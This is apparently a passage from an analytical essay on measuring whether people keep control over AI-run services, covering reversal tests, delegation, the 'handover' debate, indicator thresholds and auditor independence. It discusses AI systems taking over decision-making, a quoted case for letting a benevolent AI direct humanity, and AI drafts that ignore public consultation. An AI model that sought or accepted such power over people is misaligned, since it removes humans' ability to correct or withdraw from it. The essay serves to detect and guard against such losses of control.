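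The test should also include more than one kind of request. Chin and colleagues describe control at the level of humanity as the collective capacity to set goals and reset them. The retailer's test offers only two options, and both fit the system's general aim of keeping the shops stocked profitably. Managers who can choose between suppliers may still be unable to make the system accept lower profits for a goal such as safer warehouses.

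### Testing influence in a ministry

A ministry that uses an AI system to draft its rules can run the same case twice, which was impossible with human officials. This is useful because a ministry cannot randomly assign laws to regions as freely as a retailer assigns suppliers to shops. Suppose a transport ministry consults the public on 100 proposed rules, each with two lawful options. The system reads the responses and drafts each rule, and 72 of the drafts contain the option that most respondents wanted. The ministry might publish this result as proof that it listens to the public.

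Investigators then give a copy of the system the same 100 files with the responses reversed, so that everyone who supported the first option now supports the second. The draft changes in only 16 cases and stays the same in the other 84, so the consultation made no difference in at least 56 of the 72 matches.

Before publication, officials change seven of the 28 drafts that went against most respondents, which raises the final agreement to 79%. In records from before automation, 30 out of 100 drafts went against most respondents and officials changed 12 of them, for a final agreement of 82%. The ministry's headline figure has barely moved, but the share of unpopular drafts that officials correct has fallen from 40% to 25%. With so few cases, the drop could easily be chance, and the ministry would need several more years of records to be confident of it. The ministry should also check that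 inspectors and payment systems apply the published rule, since a change to the text may not be carried out in practice.

A ministry can have good reasons for a low score. Respondents to a consultation are rarely typical of the public, some replies may come from organised campaigns or from AI, and a ministry should sometimes overrule the majority to protect a minority. Investigators should therefore choose rules where the ministry has promised to follow public preference, such as those on where to put a crossing, and check that the responses come from real people.

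### How a loss of influence spreads

Testing companies and ministries one at a time would miss a loss of human influence that started in one part of society and spread to another. The best-developed account of this links the economy to the state. A government that taxed AI capital instead of workers would, like an oil state, have less reason to please its citizens, even if they were not poor. Anderson and colleagues also make this case, but they overstate it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Saudi Arabia's high life evaluations.

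Investigators could track the share of government revenue that comes from people's work. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes have recently supplied over four fifths of federal revenue, though some of the income tax falls on investments. If that share fell, investigators would still have to show that government had become less responsive as a result. Suppose regional governments used to amend 30% of the plans that residents objected to. Five years later, the figure is 18% in regions where AI has replaced much of the local workforce and 27% in regions where it hasn't. Some national change may explain the three-point drop in the second group, which leaves nine points that could be due to AI. The case would be stronger if the regions' tax revenue had shifted away from work before responsiveness fell, and if responsiveness had fallen most where that shift was largest.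 If responsiveness fell first, something else must have caused the drop.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a spiral that starts in culture. People form their values through culture and use those values to govern, so a distorted culture distorts politics, which leads to bad economic regulation, faster adoption of AI, and further distortion of culture. The paper says this is not speculative, because recommendation algorithms have already radicalised political debate and shifted elections. The evidence is more mixed. When Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election, they found no significant effect on political polarisation. The small effect of covert chatbot persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues also counts against a fast spiral, but neither experiment lasted long enough to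 rule out a slow one.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that economically and culturally important work could drift away from what people value without anyone being persuaded to change their mind. If people working with AI produce work that reflects human values less well, but do it faster and more cheaply than people working alone, employers will buy more of it. Researchers could look for this by giving the same brief to writers with and without AI, having readers judge whose values the results express, and recording which ones editors publish.

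Influence may also seem to spread between domains when it has a common source. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity has no central authority and owes its resilience to having many parts that fail in different ways. If banks, newspapers and ministries all use the same AI model, they may start to fail in the same way. Model updates provide a natural test for a common source. If loan approvals, story selection and permit decisions all shift in the week after one supplier updates its model, the change came from the supplier, and fixing any one of the three institutions would not solve the problem. Regulators would need to know which model each important organisation uses and when it changes.

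*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for relying on social domains that they do not describe in enough detail. The criticism is fair, particularly for claims about spillovers such as "economic power becomes political power", which is too vague to test. A testable version would be that AI companies use their profits to lobby, and legislators then drop bills those companies oppose, even when voters support the bills. In some countries, lobbying disclosures, voting records and opinion polls provide data for testing this. Researchers could compare equally popular bills that affected AI companies differently, and check whether the difference in how often they passed grew as the companies became richer.

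## Deciding whether a gap between wellbeing and control is a warning

Suppose the automated town's council now measures both wellbeing and control. Over three years, life evaluation has risen from 6.4 to 7.0, while staged appeals have begun to fail and reviewers catch fewer planted errors. Residents may have lost something important, or they may have handed over work they were glad to be rid of. The rise in wellbeing is weak evidence for either explanation, because good services would produce it in both cases. But it makes the question more urgent, because contented residents are less likely than Robodebt's victims to report a problem themselves.

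### Telling free delegation from loss

People hand over decisions all the time, and Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as a problem in itself. They note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority, and they worry most about deference without informed consent or adequate safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly accepts that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An investigator can turn these conditions into four questions:

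- Did the people who handed over the decision know what they were handing over?
- Can they take it back at a bearable cost?
- Can they contest the results?
- Has anybody used these powers lately and succeeded?

The question about success is necessary because a contract can grant every right without any of them working in practice. But a lack of recent successes doesn't prove that people have lost a power, since they may have had no reason to use it. In that case, the investigator has to run a reversal test.

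| | Trusted doctor | Navigation app | Automated benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed? | Mostly; the patient knows who is advising her, if not all the medicine | Mostly; the driver knows the app picks the route, if not how | Often not; the claimant may not know that a system decided |
| Can withdraw? | Usually, by refusing treatment or changing doctor | Yes, at the next junction | Only by giving up the income |
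| Can contest? | Yes, with a second opinion or a complaint | Barely, but she can ignore it | Only by appealing |
| Powers used successfully? | Patients often change doctors | Drivers ignore directions every day | Varies, so someone has to test it |

A patient who relies on a specialist has usually delegated freely. This is less true if she can reach only one specialist, or if the treatment is an operation that nobody can undo. She cannot withdraw from an operation afterwards, so she needs to know much more about it beforehand than she would about a cough medicine.

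The driver has little influence over the app's advice, but this hardly matters when she can ignore it without any penalty. However, her decision to delegate also affects people who never made that choice. Families on a quiet street that the app uses as a short cut did not delegate anything, and they cannot switch off the app on other people's phones. An investigator should therefore ask the four questions about each affected group.

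The benefits claimant has not delegated anything either. A legislature or a minister chose the system, and she cannot leave it, so appeals have to protect her in the way that ignoring the app protects the driver. The investigator then has to ask the same questions about the legislature, namely whether its members understood what they were automating and could cancel it. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. An automated benefits office may be acceptable if claimants can win appeals and voters can get the rules changed. Under Robodebt, claimants could often win appeals, but the rule stayed the same for years.

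### Consent that is hard to interpret

People sometimes freely choose to give up control permanently. A retiree who buys an annuity gives her savings to an insurer in exchange for a fixed income for life, and usually cannot get the money back. But she knows how much she has given up, and the insurer can't later decide to pay her less, so her guaranteed value is still high. A permanent handover to an AI system that could change the terms of the handover would offer her neither protection. It would also bind people born after others agreed to it.

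Some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed are harder to judge. Users gave Claude titles such as "Master", asked its permission for basic decisions and wrote things like "I submit", though any of them could have ended the conversation. Sharma and colleagues allow that people's high ratings of potentially disempowering conversations could reflect a robust desire to defer, so an investigator should not assume that these users had lost control. The investigator could learn more by asking some of them to make the same kinds of decision alone for a fortnight and seeing whether they can.

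Satisfied users may also disapprove of their own reliance. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) surveyed American adults about their chatbot use. Most reactions were positive, but 39% of users said they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% had felt manipulated. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) connects autonomy with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, or desires about what to want. Someone who keeps consulting a chatbot while wishing she would think for herself is not living by her second-order desires, even if she rates every answer highly. This is only weak evidence that she has lost control, since many people who say they watch too much television could easily stop. But such users would be good candidates for an exit test.

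### Whether satisfied people have lost anything

The four questions can show that people have lost control, but not whether the loss matters if they are thriving. Some people who expect very capable AI think it might not, and favour what is often called handover, in which humanity lets AI direct its future and lives comfortably under it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) opposes the idea but quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's strong version of it. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned with human interests, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

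There is a good argument that a gap between wellbeing and control is not a warning. Control is valuable largely because it helps people live well, and people in control have often made each other's lives terrible. Most individuals have almost no influence over national policy, so they would give up very little. Some kinds of control are also bad. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that control over oneself is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, is not. If a benevolent AI took power from tyrants and made everyone else healthier and richer, it would be hard to say how it had harmed those other people.

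Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and asks when most of humanity would have consented. The doubt about benevolence seems decisive in practice. People would have to judge the AI partly by how it behaved in tests, and perhaps by its own explanations, and if they judged wrongly they could no longer correct the mistake. A defender can fairly reply that the argument always assumed an aligned AI, but then it does not apply to a council or company whose system nobody has shown to be aligned.

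Others hold that control matters in itself. *When Autonomy Breaks* cites the claim that there was no reason to free a slave who could be happy without autonomy. Anyone who rejects that claim seems to value control for more than the happiness it brings. Many people appear to feel the same about AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies present as successes. In it, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Another question offered a carefree life like that of a well-cared-for pet dog, with little role or control, and two thirds said no (Koenfucius, 2026, *Rule by AI*).

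People who answer this way can still use AI heavily without contradicting themselves. In the survey by Rainie and Anderson, 65% of American adults had used a chatbot in the past week. Someone can let a chatbot plan her meals and still want people to decide whether the country goes to war.

The claim that people often mispredict what they will enjoy, and would be happy as pets once they had tried it, is a poor defence of handover, because people whose preferences had adapted to that life would also say they were happy. A better reply to the argument about slavery is that real slavery involved violence and owners who profited from it, so people's reaction to it may not be a reliable guide to life under an AI that wanted nothing from them. Someone who objects to a kind master only because he might not stay kind probably does not value control for its own sake, and it is hard to see what further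 argument would persuade them to.

### Control as insurance

Even people who care only about wellbeing have a reason to want control, because whoever provides for them may change. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state might stop looking after its people once it can rely on AI instead of them. A company's AI system could also change after a takeover, a hack or a new round of training.

An example with invented figures shows how much this insurance could be worth. Suppose people rate their lives at 7 if they run things themselves, and at 9 if they hand everything to an AI provider that treats them well. Each year after the first, there is a 2% chance that the provider permanently starts treating them badly, after which they rate their lives at 3 and cannot leave. Over 50 years, a full handover gives an average rating of about 6.8, slightly below the 7 they would have had by never using the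 provider.

They could also use the provider but keep the staff and skills needed to leave. If this lowers their life rating by half a point, they rate their lives at 8.5 while the provider is good, then leave and go back to 7, for an average of about 8. Keeping the ability to leave is better than a full handover whenever the yearly risk is above roughly 0.5%. If people might panic and abandon a good system after one scandal, the risk would have to be higher to justify keeping that ability.

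A more fundamental objection is that people may have no lasting way to keep control. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that every proposed alternative to handover, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. It discusses computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to stay in control by using AI to monitor and contain other AI, though Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the current path.

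If Mowshowitz is right, the exit in the example disappears once AI becomes capable enough. That would make it more important to measure control before then, because the measurements could show whether the exit was closing. The insurance argument is therefore enough reason to treat an unexplained fall in control as a warning, whether or not control has value in itself.

### Combining several indicators

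One bad result may be chance, so the council has to decide how many indicators must look bad before it acts. The figures in this example are invented too. Suppose the council tracks five indicators: staged appeals, planted errors, switching trials, shutdown drills, and whether the system's drafts follow public requests. Each gives a false alarm 10% of the time when control is intact and detects a real loss 60% of the time. The indicators are independent, meaning that among towns that have kept control, an alarm on one does not change the chance of an alarm on another, and the same is true among towns that have lost it. Suppose also that one in ten of the towns examined has lost control.

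| Indicators needed to raise the alarm | False alarm when control is intact | Real losses detected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 41% | 99% | 21% |
| At least 2 | 8% | 91% | 55% |
| At least 3 | 0.9% | 68% | 90% |
| At least 4 | 0.05% | 34% | 99% |

If an alarm from any one of the five indicators counts as a warning, a town that has kept control gets a false warning 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and a real loss of control goes undetected only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Requiring alarms from at least three indicators almost eliminates false warnings but misses nearly a third of real losses.

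The number of indicators that should trigger a response depends on what the response is. If exactly one indicator sounds, the chance that the town has lost control is only about 2.5%, down from the council's initial 10% because the other four stayed quiet. The council should probably only repeat that test with more cases. If exactly two sound, the chance is 26%, which is high enough to justify paying for an outside investigation. If three sound, it is 83%, and the council should stop automating more services and begin rebuilding its own capacity.

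Repeated checks produce more false alarms. Over ten yearly rounds, a town that kept control throughout would have a 57% chance of at least one false alarm if two indicators were enough to raise it, but only an 8% chance if three were required. Repetition also makes the council more likely to catch a real loss, but by less than if each year's results were independent, because a test that misses a certain kind of loss this year will probably miss it next year too.

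Another weakness of counting alarms is that it treats every indicator alike. If 50 out of 50 staged appeals against obvious errors fail, appeals do not work in that town, whatever the other four indicators show. Good results on those indicators might show that residents have some other way to change things, such as leaving, but they would not make the appeals result a false alarm.

### When indicators are not independent

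Real indicators are likely to be correlated. A flu outbreak could slow the appeals office and tire the reviewers in the same month. Three indicators might also use data from one faulty records system. The investigators' software might run on the same AI model as the system they are testing and miss the same errors.

Suppose that half of the time all five indicators give the same result, and the other half they are independent. Any two of them then have a correlation of 0.5, although each is as accurate as before:

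| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Always the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1: false alarms | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| At least 1: losses detected | 99% | 79% | 60% |
| At least 3: false alarms | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |
| At least 3: losses detected | 68% | 64% | 60% |

Each rule gets worse at what it did best. The rule requiring one indicator used to miss 1% of losses and now misses about 21%. The rule requiring three produces six times as many false alarms as before, so only about 57% of its alarms are real, down from 90%. Even a correlation of 0.1 would roughly double that rule's false alarms. In the extreme case, the council has paid for five indicators that together provide no more information than one.

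Indicators should be correlated across a mixed group of towns, because a real loss of control would affect several of them at once. Correlation is damaging when it remains among towns in the same condition. Investigators could estimate part of this remaining correlation by running the tests in towns where direct checks have shown that control is intact, then counting how often two tests give false alarms together. They could reduce it by using different data, staff and software for each test.

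### Why one combined index would hide the problem

If the council averaged wellbeing and control into a single number, it could hide a loss of control. If wellbeing rose from 6 to 8 while control, on a similar scale, fell from 8 to 6, the average would be 7 in both years. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root, which penalises very low scores, would also hide the change, because the result would be 6.9 both times.

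The choice of weights is also a judgement about value. An equally weighted average assumes that one extra point of wellbeing makes up for one lost point of control. Someone who believes that satisfied people have lost nothing would give control no weight, while someone who sees control as insurance would want a minimum level of it, however high wellbeing rose. Reporting the two figures separately lets both people use the same data.

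Subtracting one score from the other is no better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* discusses a similar gap, between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, and cautions that a numerical difference means little unless the two quantities have comparable definitions. It adds that an unchanged gap may already be unsafe and that a widening one may still leave a safe margin. So for the town, the level of control matters more than its distance from the wellbeing score. If wellbeing rises from 7 to 9 while control stays at 7, the gap widens by two points without any loss of control.

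The council could publish the two figures side by side, with the results of each control test underneath. It might reasonably combine several tests of the same thing, such as planted errors in two permit offices, but it should also report the worst office's result. An average of 70% could come from one office that catches 95% of errors and another that catches 45%.

### How people game the measures

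Once a control measure affects budgets or careers, people have a reason to improve the figure without improving control. Suppose a ministry requires benefits offices to uphold at least 30% of appeals, as proof that appeals work. One office receives 1,000 appeals and finds that only 200 deserve to succeed. It could reach the target by wrongly refusing another 143 claimants, making them appeal for money it owed them, and then upholding their appeals. That would bring its success rate to 343 in 1,143, or just over 30%.

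Staged tests are harder to game in this way, but staff may learn to recognise them. They might notice newly created accounts or unusually tidy forms and give those cases special care. Investigators could check for this by comparing staged appeals with a sample of real cases that independent experts have decided again. If the office corrects 90% of staged errors but only 60% of similar real ones, either it is spotting the tests or the staged errors are too easy. Investigators should change the test cases regularly and keep some methods secret until the results are out.

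Outsiders cannot check a method that is kept secret. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules for choosing test cases in advance and the cases themselves afterwards.

### Who should run the tests

The council should not be the only body testing its own system, since it may depend on the supplier and would be embarrassed by bad results. But an independent body can lose control too. Its budget may shrink, its best staff may leave, or its access may come to depend on the organisation it examines. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop in which somebody senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. They note that sensing can fail through bias, delay or the sensor breaking down completely. A measuring body that has become timid is particularly dangerous because it may keep publishing reports on time, with normal-looking figures.

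AI makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. If they can understand the benefits system only by asking an assistant from the company that built it, they still depend on that company even if their pay comes from a separate budget.

At least two bodies with different funders and different tools should therefore run the tests, since two that answer to the same minister would probably keep quiet about the same losses. Each needs a legal right of access, funding fixed for several years, and the right to publish without approval. Newspapers and universities could repeat some of the work cheaply. A local newspaper could afford to run the 50 staged appeals described earlier, but the law would have to protect the people who submit them.

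The measuring body should also be tested. A court or parliamentary committee could arrange for one office to ignore a batch of staged appeals for a month, then check whether the body noticed and said so publicly. Missing an agreed publication date or losing access to data should count as an alarm by itself. Otherwise a government could avoid bad results by stopping the measurement.

### Setting thresholds in advance

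Agreeing on indicators and alarm thresholds before the results arrive limits selective reading by both an organisation and its critics. An organisation that decides afterwards what counts as alarming can nearly always explain the results away, for example by saying that the drill came at a busy time, that the new reviewers were still learning, or that residents seem happy. Critics can pick out whichever indicator looks bad. With 20 independent indicators that each raise a false alarm 10% of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one will look bad in a town that has lost no control.

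A threshold also has to leave enough time to recover. Suppose the town needs at least ten planners to run the permit system without AI, is losing two a year, and takes three years to train replacements. If the council counts its planners once a year, it could be up to a year late in noticing a shortage. The alarm should therefore sound at

10 + 2 × (3 + 1) = 18 planners

At 18, the town still looks well staffed, and residents probably won't have noticed anything. Waiting until ten remained would leave it below the minimum for years, even if training began that day.

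Nobody appears to have followed an AI-run service from intact control to lost control with all of these tests in place, so the order in which indicators fall has to be inferred from other cases. In V-Dem's records, freedom of expression often falls before the quality of elections. Under Robodebt, the share of debts that the department cancelled or reduced was high long before the government changed the rule. By analogy, outsiders' access to information, staff skills and reviewers' ability to catch errors might deteriorate before formal rights do. Turnout and satisfaction with services would probably change late, if at all. The order could easily differ between services, and a sudden change of supplier might damage everything at once. The council should therefore keep running even the tests that it expects to respond late.

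Each threshold needs a planned response, a deadline and a named person responsible. For example, if reviewers catch fewer than 70% of planted errors in two successive quarters, the head of the permit office has 30 days to cut each reviewer's caseload or stop the system from issuing refusals. Without such a rule, an alarm would not oblige the council to act, and satisfied voters would be unlikely to demand action. Some thresholds will turn out to be wrong, but any change should apply only from the next round of tests, so that nobody can cancel an alarm that has already sounded.
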